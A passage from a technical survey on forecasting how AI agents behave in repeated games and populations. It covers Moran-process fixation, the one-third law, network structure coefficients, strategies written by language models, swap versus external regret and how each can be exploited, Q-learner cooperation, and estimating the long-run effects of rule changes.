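Dongre and colleagues present their equation as a way to interpret the results and don't test whether the current divergence is enough to predict the next one. It probably isn't in the rewriting task, because the conflicting requests get stronger each turn, so the same divergence may lead to different changes at turn 2 and turn 7. A more convincing test would run for hundreds of turns with requests of constant strength, start some conversations at a high divergence, and check whether their divergence falls to the same level as in the rest.

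## Populations in which successful agents are copied

The forecasts so far hold for as long as an agent stays in use, but users can switch. An agent that earns its users little may lose most of them, and one that earns a lot may spread until it mostly meets copies of itself. The extortionate strategy described earlier earns up to 3.73 a round against a cooperator but only 1 against a copy, so its earnings would fall as it spread. To forecast an agent's total effect, we also need to predict how many people will use it.

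### The Moran process

Patrick Moran introduced the standard model of this kind in 1958 to study genes. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that it can equally describe people who imitate a successful "teacher". Suppose N users each run an agent that has either strategy A or strategy B. Each step of the process goes as follows:

1. Every agent plays every other agent.
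2. Each user gets a fitness of 1 + w × (their agent's average payoff), where w is the intensity of selection.
3. One user, picked at random, gives up their strategy.
4. That user copies someone whom they pick with probability proportional to fitness.

These steps repeat until everyone runs the same strategy, which biologists call *fixation*.

Let a be A's payoff against A, b its payoff against B, c B's payoff against A, and d B's payoff against B. If i users run A, the average payoffs are

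A: [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

B: [ci + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1).

The table of pairwise payoffs contains everything about the agents' behaviour that is needed to predict which strategy spreads, because the copying process uses no other information about how they behave. For memory-one strategies, a tester can calculate the table from the cooperation probabilities.

The table has to include each agent's payoff against its own copies, which a test against outside opponents would not measure. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* describes strategies trained to win Moran processes, two of which open with a "handshake" that lets them recognise their own copies.

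If f_A(i) and f_B(i) are the fitnesses when i users run A, the number of A users is f_B(i)/f_A(i) times as likely to fall as to rise. A standard formula for random walks, which *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* applies to cancer cells, then gives the chance that a single A user's strategy takes over:

ρ_A = 1 / (1 + Σ Π f_B(i)/f_A(i)),

where the product runs over i from 1 to k, and the sum over k from 1 to N − 1. If payoffs have no influence, every ratio is 1 and ρ_A is 1/N. Selection favours a takeover by A if ρ_A is above 1/N.

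### The one-third law

When w is very small, the number of A users wanders almost at random. A's payoff advantage when it has i users then affects ρ_A with a weight proportional to N − i. Low counts get more weight because every takeover passes through them, while many attempts die out before reaching high counts. With these weights, the average share of A users in a large population is one-third.

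Payoffs change linearly with that share, so it is enough to compare them at that one point. Selection favours a takeover by A if A earns more than B when a third of users run it:

a + 2b > c + 2d.

This is the *one-third law*, from Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*.

Take tit-for-tat as A and always-defect as B, in matches of n rounds without errors. The total payoffs are:

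| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3n | n − 1 |
| **Always-defect** | n + 4 | n |

Under the law, selection favours tit-for-tat if 3n + 2(n − 1) > (n + 4) + 2n, which simplifies to n > 3, where n is the number of rounds in a match. In a small population of N users, the threshold is higher, at (6N + 3)/(2N − 4) rounds, which is 3.75 for 12 users and 5.5 for five.

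A lone tit-for-tat user earns less than the defectors, so the strategy has to gain its first few copies by luck. In ten-round matches, it earns more than always-defect once eight of 100 users have it, but most attempts fail before then. Baek and colleagues calculate that a lone tit-for-tat user in a population of 100 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a strategy with no advantage. The law identifies which newcomers have better odds than this baseline, but even those will probably disappear.

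### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

Always-defect may also be able to invade tit-for-tat, so a forecaster needs to know which of them is more common in the long run. Suppose that users occasionally pick a strategy at random instead of copying, which biologists call mutation. The population then keeps changing and has a stationary distribution. If mutation is rare, nearly all of that time goes to populations that are entirely A or entirely B, in the ratio

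ρ_A / ρ_B = Π f_A(i)/f_B(i), with i from 1 to N − 1.

In a large population under weak selection, A is more common if

a + b > c + d.

This means A earns more when half the users run each strategy. Economists call such a strategy *risk-dominant*, because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal report that the same condition applies to many copying processes, at any mutation rate and intensity of selection. For tit-for-tat, the condition is 2n > 5, so three rounds are enough.

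Economists derive the same inequality differently. Suppose users always switch to whichever strategy currently earns more, apart from rare mistakes. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends in it does not go to zero as the rate of mistakes does. In the example with ten rounds and 100 users, it takes eight simultaneous mistakes to leave universal defection and 93 to leave universal tit-for-tat. If mistakes are rare, eight at once are far more likely than 93, so universal tit-for-tat is the stochastically stable state.

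The strategy that wins needn't be the best one for everybody. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies players who start again whenever their actions disagree. In this game, cooperation is stable only after an initial period of mutual defection. Populations tend to end up with a longer period of defection than stability requires, because more starting mixtures of strategies lead to it.

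Adding a third strategy can change which strategy is predicted to be the most common. For several strategies under rare mutation and weak selection, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal score each strategy by summing a + b − c − d over its rivals. If users may also choose always-cooperate, the scores in a game of n rounds are 2n − 5 for tit-for-tat, n + 5 for always-defect and −3n for always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat is then the most common only if the game lasts more than ten rounds, compared with more than 2.5 without always-cooperate, because always-defect gains from playing against unconditional cooperators.

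If mutation is frequent, all three strategies stay about equally common, and always-defect does best because it has the highest average payoff. It leads by 5/3 of a point per match, however long the matches are. A payoff table for two agents is therefore not enough to predict the outcome if users might also try a third.

### Who copies whom

The model assumes that everyone meets everyone else, while real firms deal mostly with their own suppliers and may copy mostly their competitors. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, prove that under weak selection a single number, σ, captures the effect of such a structure on which of two strategies is more common. A is more common if

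σa + b > c + σd.

The *structure coefficient* σ depends on the network, the copying rule, the population size N and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. If everyone meets everyone, σ is (N − 2)/N. If each user has k neighbours in a large regular network, and a randomly chosen user copies a neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1).

A larger σ gives more weight to how a strategy does against itself, since users of the same strategy tend to be neighbours. For tit-for-tat the condition is n > 5/(2σ). When each user has four neighbours, σ is 5/3, so two rounds are enough. On a ring, where each user has two neighbours, σ is 3, so cooperation prevails even in a single round.

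The average number of neighbours isn't always enough to find σ. On a star, where one central user connects to everyone else, σ is exactly 1, although most users have only one neighbour. The network also stops favouring cooperation if the copying rule first picks a successful user and then replaces a random neighbour's strategy with theirs. Predictions for more than two strategies require two coefficients instead of one (Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, 2011).

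Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, separate the effect of the network from that of repeated play. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a benefit. If the game lasts one round, cooperation prevails when the benefit is more than τ times the cost, where τ depends on the network. (In some networks τ is negative, and selection favours paying to harm others.) If the game is repeated, the threshold becomes

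(Lτ + 1) / (τ + L),

where the indicator L depends on the available strategies, the error rate and the chance of another round. Its value shows what repetition does:

- If L is above 1, repetition helps cooperation, and smaller values help more.
- If L is infinite, the threshold is τ and repetition makes no difference.
- If L is negative, repetition makes cooperation harder. With τ = 4 and L = −20, for example, the threshold rises from 4 to 4.9.

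For endless games without errors, L is 5 if players can use any deterministic reactive strategy and about 2.2 if they can use any deterministic memory-one strategy. With τ = 4, the thresholds are 2.3 and 1.6, respectively. But any errors make L infinite for the deterministic reactive strategies.

L falls as memory gets longer. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson's proof about memory, which covers only a single pair of players. L describes the whole set of strategies that users might try, rather than any one agent's policy, so a tester can't calculate it from one agent's transcripts.

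### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models wrote the strategies in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. One prompt described the game ("Default"), another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy ("Refine"), and a third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation ("Prose"). Each model wrote 25 strategies of each type for each prompt.

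Twelve players then went through a Moran process in which fitness was total payoff. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy with that attitude for every 1,000-round match. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

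Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per condition. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over, as a range across models and prompts:

| | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | The same with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | The same with noise |
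|---|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs had no influence | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| Willis and colleagues | 4–19 | 15–37 | 35–66 | 41–63 |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, US models | 2–27 | 14–40 | 12–65 | 52–77 |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models | 1–23 | 25–44 | 17–70 | 55–80 |

Without noise, aggression nearly always did worse than chance. In noiseless populations that started with equal numbers of each type, cooperative players won most often in 4 of 6 combinations of model and prompt in the original study, 10 of 12 for the newer US models and 6 of 12 for the Chinese ones. These counts are less reliable than the aggressive share because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert a tenth of the Chinese strategies into code, the most frequent winner changed in 5 of the 12 combinations and the cooperative count rose from 6 to 9, but the aggressive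 share never moved by more than four percentage points.

The published payoff tables are enough to predict the aggressive share without simulating anything. With the Default prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earned 1.56 a round against each other and about 1.43 against the rest. The other strategies earned about 1.44 against aggressive ones and 2.98 among themselves. If we treat cooperative and neutral players as one type, the fixation formula, adapted to start from four or eight aggressive players, gives the following:

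| Default prompt | 4 aggressive: calculated | Simulated | 8 aggressive: calculated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 21% | 14% | 61% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 4% | 36% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with noise | 14% | 15% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 1% | 20% | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 | 9% | 8% | 41% | 45% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts this agreement, since the simulations use only payoffs. The agreement also means that extra runs add little. The main uncertainty is whether a model would write similar strategies if asked again. Zúñiga Bolívar cautions that the results apply only to the one set of strategies that each model wrote.

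Reducing the payoff table to a single number can remove information needed for the forecast. Zúñiga Bolívar proposes an index that divides the aggressive strategies' average payoff by the cooperative strategies' average, so a higher value suggests that aggression does relatively better. With the Default prompt, the index is higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.61) than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.51), but when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression won less often for Claude (12% of the time) than for Gemini (24%). When most players are aggressive, their opponents are mostly aggressive too. Against aggressive opponents, Claude's aggressive strategies earn only 1.00 while its cooperative ones earn 1.89, whereas Gemini's earn almost the same (1.23 and 1.24). The index hides this difference because it gives all three types of opponent equal weight.

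The tables also help to explain the effect of noise. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise cut non-aggressive players' payoffs against each other from 2.98 to about 2.11 but hardly changed the aggressive players' payoffs. With less difference between the strategies, the result moved towards the 33% expected by chance. This explanation is simpler than Willis and colleagues' suggestion that noise makes deliberate defections harder to recognise, but it can't account for results above 33%. Those occurred in 10 of the 24 noisy combinations with equal starting numbers in the two 2026 studies, and the highest was 44%, for Qwen3-Max.

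### When the assumptions fail

The inequalities assume weak selection, but selection in these experiments isn't weak. According to the one-third law, selection should favour a non-aggressive newcomer among ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default strategies, since a + 2b (6.09) is greater than c + 2d (5.80). The exact formula gives the newcomer an 8.0% chance of taking over a population of 12, slightly below the 8.3% expected by chance. When the two sides of an inequality are this close, the full formula is safer.

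Mutation in these models is also a random choice among strategies, whereas a language model asked for a new strategy may favour cooperation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each of ten generations and advised their replacements. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, but a bias in how the language models wrote new strategies could have produced the same trends without selection. A control group in which survival doesn't depend on payoff, like the neutral condition in the 2026 study, can separate the effects of selection from those of bias.

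Real agents may change strategy when conditions change. In a finite population, scaling up all payoffs by the same factor strengthens selection, which helped defectors in the model from *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). The five language models in that study became more cooperative on average as payoffs grew. These results aren't directly comparable, because the language models weren't competing to survive, but they suggest that a payoff table measured at low stakes may be wrong at high stakes. An agent that learns during a match has no fixed payoff table.

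The least realistic assumption is probably that people copy whatever earns the most. Price is easy to include by subtracting it from the user's payoff. Fines can also go into the payoff table, as *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper models users and AI developers as two populations, each of which copies its more successful members.

Suppose a developer earns 3 a round from a user, safety costs 1 a round, and the fine for an unsafe system is 0.5. If users adopt without checking, a safe developer earns 2 a round and an unsafe one earns 2.5. If users check every round and leave after one bad experience, an unsafe developer averages 0.25 a round over ten rounds. But checking is costly, so once most developers are safe, users who don't check do better and others copy them. Unsafe systems then become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe systems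 are widely adopted in the long run only when fines exceed the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally.

Brand is harder to include because it affects copying without affecting payoffs. Tarnita and colleagues' proof requires that the copying rule distinguish the two strategies only by their payoffs. This condition fails if one agent has a familiar name or is the default assistant on a phone. If brand makes users 10% more likely to copy A at any given payoff, then with rare mutation the ratio of time spent at all-A to time spent at all-B is multiplied by 1.1^(N − 1). This factor is 2.9 for 12 users and about 12,500 for 100, so a small advantage in marketing could outweigh a clear disadvantage in payoffs.

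## Agents and counterparts that learn during the interaction

The calculations so far treat each agent's strategy as fixed for the length of a match. Suppose instead that an agent cooperates for 100 rounds, works out what it would have earned by defecting against the same moves, and from then on repeats whichever action did better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is always defection. Against a tit-for-tat counterpart, both players earn 3 a round until the agent switches, and soon afterwards both earn 1. A tester who stops at round 100 records cooperation probabilities of (1, 1, 1, 1) and wrongly predicts that both will go on earning 3.

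A learning rule is still a policy, but it may use the whole history, so results that assume a short memory no longer apply. If the counterpart also learns, each side's behaviour depends on what the other has done so far. A forecaster then needs a summary of how the agent learns, and the most studied candidate is regret.

### External and swap regret

An agent's *external regret* is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, by playing its best single action in every round, if the counterpart's moves had stayed the same. *Swap regret* is the average gain it would have made by choosing the best replacement for each action separately, as in "whenever I did X, I should have done Y". An algorithm is *no-regret* if its external regret shrinks to zero as the game goes on, whatever the other players do, and *no-swap-regret* if the same is true of its swap regret.

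With two actions, one kind of regret vanishes exactly when the other does, so an example of the difference needs three. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, motivate their work with sellers whose algorithms trade on a marketplace that someone else owns. Suppose the owner decides each day whether to promote a seller's listing, while the seller's agent decides whether to stock premium, discount or standard goods. The agent's payoff stands first:

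| | Premium | Discount | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner promotes** | 1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Owner doesn't promote** | −5, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The agent picks whatever would have earned the most so far, and ties go the owner's way. The owner promotes the listing for 50 days and then stops:

| Days | Owner | Agent's choice | Agent earns | Premium would earn | Discount would earn | Standard would earn |
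|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Promotes | Premium | 50 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| 51–60 | Doesn't | Premium | −50 | −50 | 10 | 0 |
| 61–100 | Doesn't | Standard | 0 | −200 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

No single choice would have earned more than 0 over the 100 days, so the agent's external regret is zero. But on each of the 40 days when it stocked standard goods, it would have earned 1 more with discount goods, so its swap regret is 40/100 = 0.4 a day.

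### What low regret guarantees

Both kinds of regret depend only on the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurs. If every player's swap regret is near zero, those shares nearly satisfy the definition of a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player can gain by replacing one action with another every time they would play it. The usual example is a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, where neither driver gains by ignoring the signal. Low external regret gives only a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to one fixed action throughout.

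Play approaches a set of such distributions but may keep moving within it, so the forecast is usually a range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the range is very narrow. Always defecting would have earned an agent 2 more in each round where both agents cooperated and 1 more in each round where only it cooperated, so its external regret per round is at least its cooperation rate. An agent with a regret of 0.05 per round therefore cooperates at most 5% of the time.

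Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout have a regret of 2 a round, although each earns three times as much as either player in a pair with no regret. Regret is calculated with the counterpart's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that a defection would provoke. A tester who treats low regret as a sign of competence would therefore mark down agents that sustain cooperation.

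In some games, low regret also puts a floor under total welfare. Tim Roughgarden introduced the relevant condition, *smoothness*, in 2009. Let W(a) be the sum of all payoffs when the players choose the joint action a, and let a* be the best joint action for the group. The game is smooth with constants λ and μ if, for every a,

Σ (player i's payoff from playing its part of a* while the others play a) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a).

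The bound follows in two steps. Each player's average payoff is at least what it would have earned by always playing its part of a*, minus its regret. Adding this up over the players and applying the smoothness condition gives

average W ≥ λW(a*) − μ × (average W) − total regret,

and so

average W ≥ [λW(a*) − total regret] / (1 + μ).

For example, suppose delivery agents each choose a district, and agents in the same district split its value equally. In the best arrangement, each agent has a valuable district to itself. An agent that moves to that district gets its full value if nobody else is there. If somebody is, that value already counts towards W(a). The condition therefore holds with λ = μ = 1, so agents with no regret collect at least half of the best possible total.

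Agents with no regret may earn little more than half of the best possible total. Suppose there are ten agents, one district worth 10 and nine worth 1 each. All ten agents may choose the first district and split its value. Each earns 1 and would gain nothing by moving, so the total is 10 out of a possible 19. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with no regret end up with 2 out of a possible 6, so having no regret does not in general guarantee more than a third of the best total.

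An auditor who can't see the players' policies can still calculate the floor, because it requires only the game and the players' regrets. However, every player must have low regret, and the floor applies only to the group's total payoff, so a single agent can still do badly.

### How a strategic counterpart exploits low external regret

In the marketplace example, the owner earns 2 on each of the last 40 days and nothing before that, an average of 0.8 a day. No constant behaviour would have earned it more than 0. If the owner promotes the listing less than half the time, the agent learns to stock discount goods and the owner loses 2 a day. If the owner promotes it at least half the time, it earns zero or less on average from standard goods and nothing from premium goods. The owner profits only by building up a good record for premium goods and a bad one for discount goods, and then changing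 its behaviour.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) explains that many standard no-regret algorithms have this weakness, including Multiplicative Weights, which gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. Like the agent in the example, these algorithms nearly always choose an action with one of the best records so far. For example, Braverman and colleagues found in 2018 that an auctioneer facing such a bidder can extract the full value of everything the bidder wins.

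Low swap regret removes the opportunity. If swap regret is zero, premium must be a best reply to the owner's mix of moves across the rounds in which the agent chose premium, and the same holds for the other two actions. The owner's average payoff is then a weighted average of the payoffs it could have had by using each of those mixes throughout, so the best constant mix does at least as well.

The argument fails when there are several learners. If two sellers both have zero swap regret, each seller's choice is a best reply on average over the rounds in which it made that choice, but the other seller's choice varies within those rounds. Among the rounds with a given pair of choices, a seller's choice may not be a best reply, so the owner may again gain by changing its behaviour over time. Collina and colleagues prove that low individual swap regret doesn't prevent this. They construct algorithms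 that do prevent it, but the sellers have to coordinate on using them, and the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No fast algorithm can provide the same protection in general unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. An auditor therefore can't certify a market of agents by certifying each agent separately.

A learner can sometimes benefit from being open to manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract problems in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

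### Regret in language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured external regret in language models that are now several generations old. In the basic tests, a model repeatedly chose among a few actions and saw after each round how every action would have performed. The losses changed arbitrarily in some tests and followed a pattern in others. The models also played repeated games against each other. In most cases, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret fell, and play in the repeated games approached equilibrium. But in some simple cases, GPT-4's regret did not grow this slowly.

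The growth rate of an agent's regret is hard to establish from a short test. Suppose one agent's total regret after T rounds is 2√T and another's is 0.1T. After 100 rounds, the first agent has the higher average regret per round, 0.2 against 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, its average is 0.02, while the other's is still 0.1.

Park and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the low regret. Under certain assumptions about the people who produced the training data, a model trained on their decisions will behave like *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's past record and picks the action with the best noisy record. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in large classes of games some other algorithm does at least as well as this one against every counterpart and better against some. If the explanation is right, a language model could have low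 external regret and still be vulnerable to the marketplace owner's scheme. To find out, a tester would have to measure swap regret or try the scheme on the model.

Developers can also train models directly for low regret. Park and colleagues propose a training objective that penalises regret, which helped in the cases where the models had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) applies the same idea to swap regret in a very small model. A deployed agent chooses among an enormous number of possible messages, which makes swap regret much harder to control. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) gives an algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on the total number of actions, if a small hidden set of actions outperforms all the others. That assumption may be reasonable for a debate, where most possible arguments are irrelevant, but less so elsewhere.

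### The asymptotic menu

Agents with the same regret can give a counterpart very different opportunities. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe those opportunities in full with an algorithm's *asymptotic menu*. If one player has m actions and the other has n, the average result of a long match is a list of the share of rounds spent on each of the mn pairs of actions. The menu is the set of all such lists that a counterpart can bring about in the long run, together with their weighted averages.

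The shares determine both players' average payoffs, whatever the payoff tables are, and both kinds of regret. A counterpart that knows the algorithm and wants the highest average payoff therefore finds the list in the menu that gives it that payoff and plays the moves that lead there. A later paper, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), calls the menu a "sufficient summary" of the algorithm. The menu is sufficient, in the sense defined at the start, for long-run average payoffs against any counterpart that maximises its own. Like any summary based on shares of time, it can't be used to predict how long bad spells last.

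A menu must contain some response to every mix of actions, because a counterpart can always play one mix forever. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that any closed convex set that meets this condition is the menu of some learning algorithm.

They also prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu in a given game, as long as every action that is ever a best reply is sometimes the only one. It consists of all weighted averages of outcomes in which the counterpart uses a constant mix and the learner gives a best reply. In the marketplace example it has six corners:

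| Owner promotes on | Agent's best reply | Agent earns | Owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of days | Discount | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | Discount | 0 | −2 |
| 50% | Standard | 0 | 0 |
| 83% | Standard | 0 | −1.33 |
| 83% | Premium | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | Premium | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows that the agent has no swap regret can calculate this table from the agent's payoffs, without any record of its behaviour. The owner's best result is 0, and the agent then earns between 0 and 1, depending on how the owner chooses among equally good options. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm contains all of these outcomes and possibly more, such as the one in which the owner earns 0.8.

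For most agents the menu is too large to write down. Two players with ten actions each have 100 pairs of actions, and a convex set in that many dimensions may have infinitely many corners. Some menus are small, such as that of a memory-one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has at most 11 corners by the same result that limits its feasible payoffs. But a transcript of one long match shows only one point of the menu. The 2025 paper also proves that it is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible for large cases) to decide whether any learning algorithm could hold each of several possible counterparts to given payoffs.

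### When both sides learn

A menu treats the counterpart as a planner that knows the algorithm. If the counterpart also learns, the outcome depends on how the two learning processes interact. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, predict this outcome for a standard case that economists use to study collusion between pricing algorithms.

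A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Here there are four situations, the four possible outcomes of the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round the learner changes the estimate for the action it has just taken to

(1 − α) × old estimate + α × [(1 − δ) × payoff + δ × best estimate in the new situation],

where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. It chooses the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability ε it moves at random. Since α and ε stay constant, the learners never settle permanently. The long-run outcome is the share of time they spend in each pair of strategies.

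Meylahn and Schäfer compare two equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which both use win-stay, lose-shift. A learner leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of its estimates for the two actions in some situation. This is most likely in the situation where the estimates are closest, so the equilibrium in which the smallest gap between estimates is larger should last longer.

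The comparison is easy to work out without exploration. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Against a player who always defects, defecting earns P − S more than cooperating in the present round and changes nothing later. For a pair using win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap comes after mutual cooperation. Cooperating earns R now and R next round, while defecting earns T now and P next round, after which both players cooperate again. The gap is R + δR − T − δP. (Both gaps leave out a common factor of 1 − δ.) Cooperation is more stable when this is larger than P − S, so when

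δ > (T + P − R − S) / (R − P).

With exploration, the condition becomes

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 1.5 even without exploration. Since δ is always below 1, defection is predicted to dominate. If the payoffs are instead 4 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 for mutual defection, the threshold is 0.43 without exploration, 0.54 when ε is 0.1 and 0.71 when ε is 0.2.

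Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten simulations of 200 million rounds for each. They scored its predictions with the macro F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and at most 0.5 for a rule that always gives the same answer. The score depends heavily on what counts as cooperation:

| The outcome counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
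|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy pairs take up most of the time spent in the five main pairs | 0.91–0.92 |
| Mutual defection occurs in less than half of rounds | about 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs more than half as often as between two win-stay, lose-shift players | 0.7–0.9 |

The formula is thus good at predicting when learners leave mutual defection, but much worse at predicting when they mostly cooperate. Near the boundary, they spend many rounds with only one of them cooperating. Exploration also limits how much any pair can cooperate. When ε is 0.2, two win-stay, lose-shift players both cooperate in only 67% of rounds, so requiring mutual cooperation in at least half of rounds is a demanding standard.

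A forecaster needs only the payoffs, δ and ε, not transcripts. But the simulations are extremely long. With slower learning and less exploration, the results still depended on the agent's initial estimates after 200 million rounds, so Meylahn and Schäfer restricted the main test to α and ε of at least 0.1. In a real deployment, the initial estimates may matter more than the boundary.

In a population of learners, even the average cooperation rate may be a poor guide to where learning leads. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study agents that keep a partner only if both have just cooperated, and otherwise draw a new one. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. If each learner plays two rounds between updates, learning raises cooperation on average when

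b × (variance of cooperation rates) > 2c.

An agent gains from cooperating by keeping a good partner, which helps only if partners differ in how often they cooperate. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance in cooperation rates is zero and cooperation falls. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the average is the same but the variance is 0.16, so cooperation rises when b is more than 12.5 times c.

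### Agents that reason about their counterparts

A language-model agent can also try to infer its counterpart's strategy. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that keep a list of possible strategies and update the probability of each as play goes on. To act, an agent draws one strategy at random from those probabilities and plays a best reply to it. Kang proves that play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

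The theorem assumes that the counterpart's true strategy is on the list, and that the evidence eventually rules out any strategy that would call for a different reply. It also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. For forecasting, its main weakness is that it doesn't predict which of a repeated game's many equilibria will occur, or how soon.

Kang's experiments show how much is left open. Copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each other in five repeated games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, for at least 200 rounds. The model chose its moves by one of three procedures: answering directly, predicting the counterpart's next move before answering, or inferring a strategy and planning against it. The prompt for the cooperative target described a particular cooperative pattern and told the agent to expect it. The table gives the share of rounds 190–200 that matched each criterion,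 as a range across the five games:

| Criterion | Answers directly | Predicts next move | Infers strategy and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative target, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The same model with the same information reached different outcomes depending on the procedure it was used in, so a forecast based on the model alone would have failed. The planning agents' success is weaker evidence about unprompted behaviour, because their prompt specified which equilibrium to expect.

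### Forecasting the response to a new rule

Sometimes the thing to predict is how a whole population will respond to a change in the rules, such as a new pricing system for online advertisements. A short experiment can mislead because bidders need time to adapt. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, propose a method for estimating the effect after they have adapted:

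1. Assign participants at random to the old or the new rule.
2. Choose a few types of behaviour, such as bidding nearly at random or responding closely to payoffs, and specify how likely each type is to take each action.
3. Use the observed actions to estimate what share of participants follow each type of behaviour, and how those shares change over time.
4. Project the shares forward under each rule, convert them back into actions and revenue, and compare the two results.

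Suppose a new rule earns 10 from a bidder who bids honestly and 7 from one who has learned to bid low, while the old rule earns 9 from everyone. At first, 10% of bidders bid low. Each week, 20% of the honest bidders start bidding low and 5% of the low bidders return to honesty. Over the first three weeks, the new rule averages 9.22 per bidder, 0.22 more than the old rule. But the share of low bidders approaches 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, at which point the new rule earns 7.60 per bidder, 1.40 less than the old rule.

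The method assumes that the rule doesn't affect participants' initial behaviour. It also assumes that, under a given rule, the past mix of behaviours is enough to predict the next one, regardless of who else is in the experiment. Toulis and Parkes tested it on data from a laboratory experiment with 40 people, and it made smaller errors than simpler methods. This result is encouraging, but people playing simple games in a laboratory have few ways to adapt. If bidders later invent a tactic that nobody used during the experiment, none of the behaviour types in the projection will represent it.

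## Behavioural profiles measured in trained policies and language models

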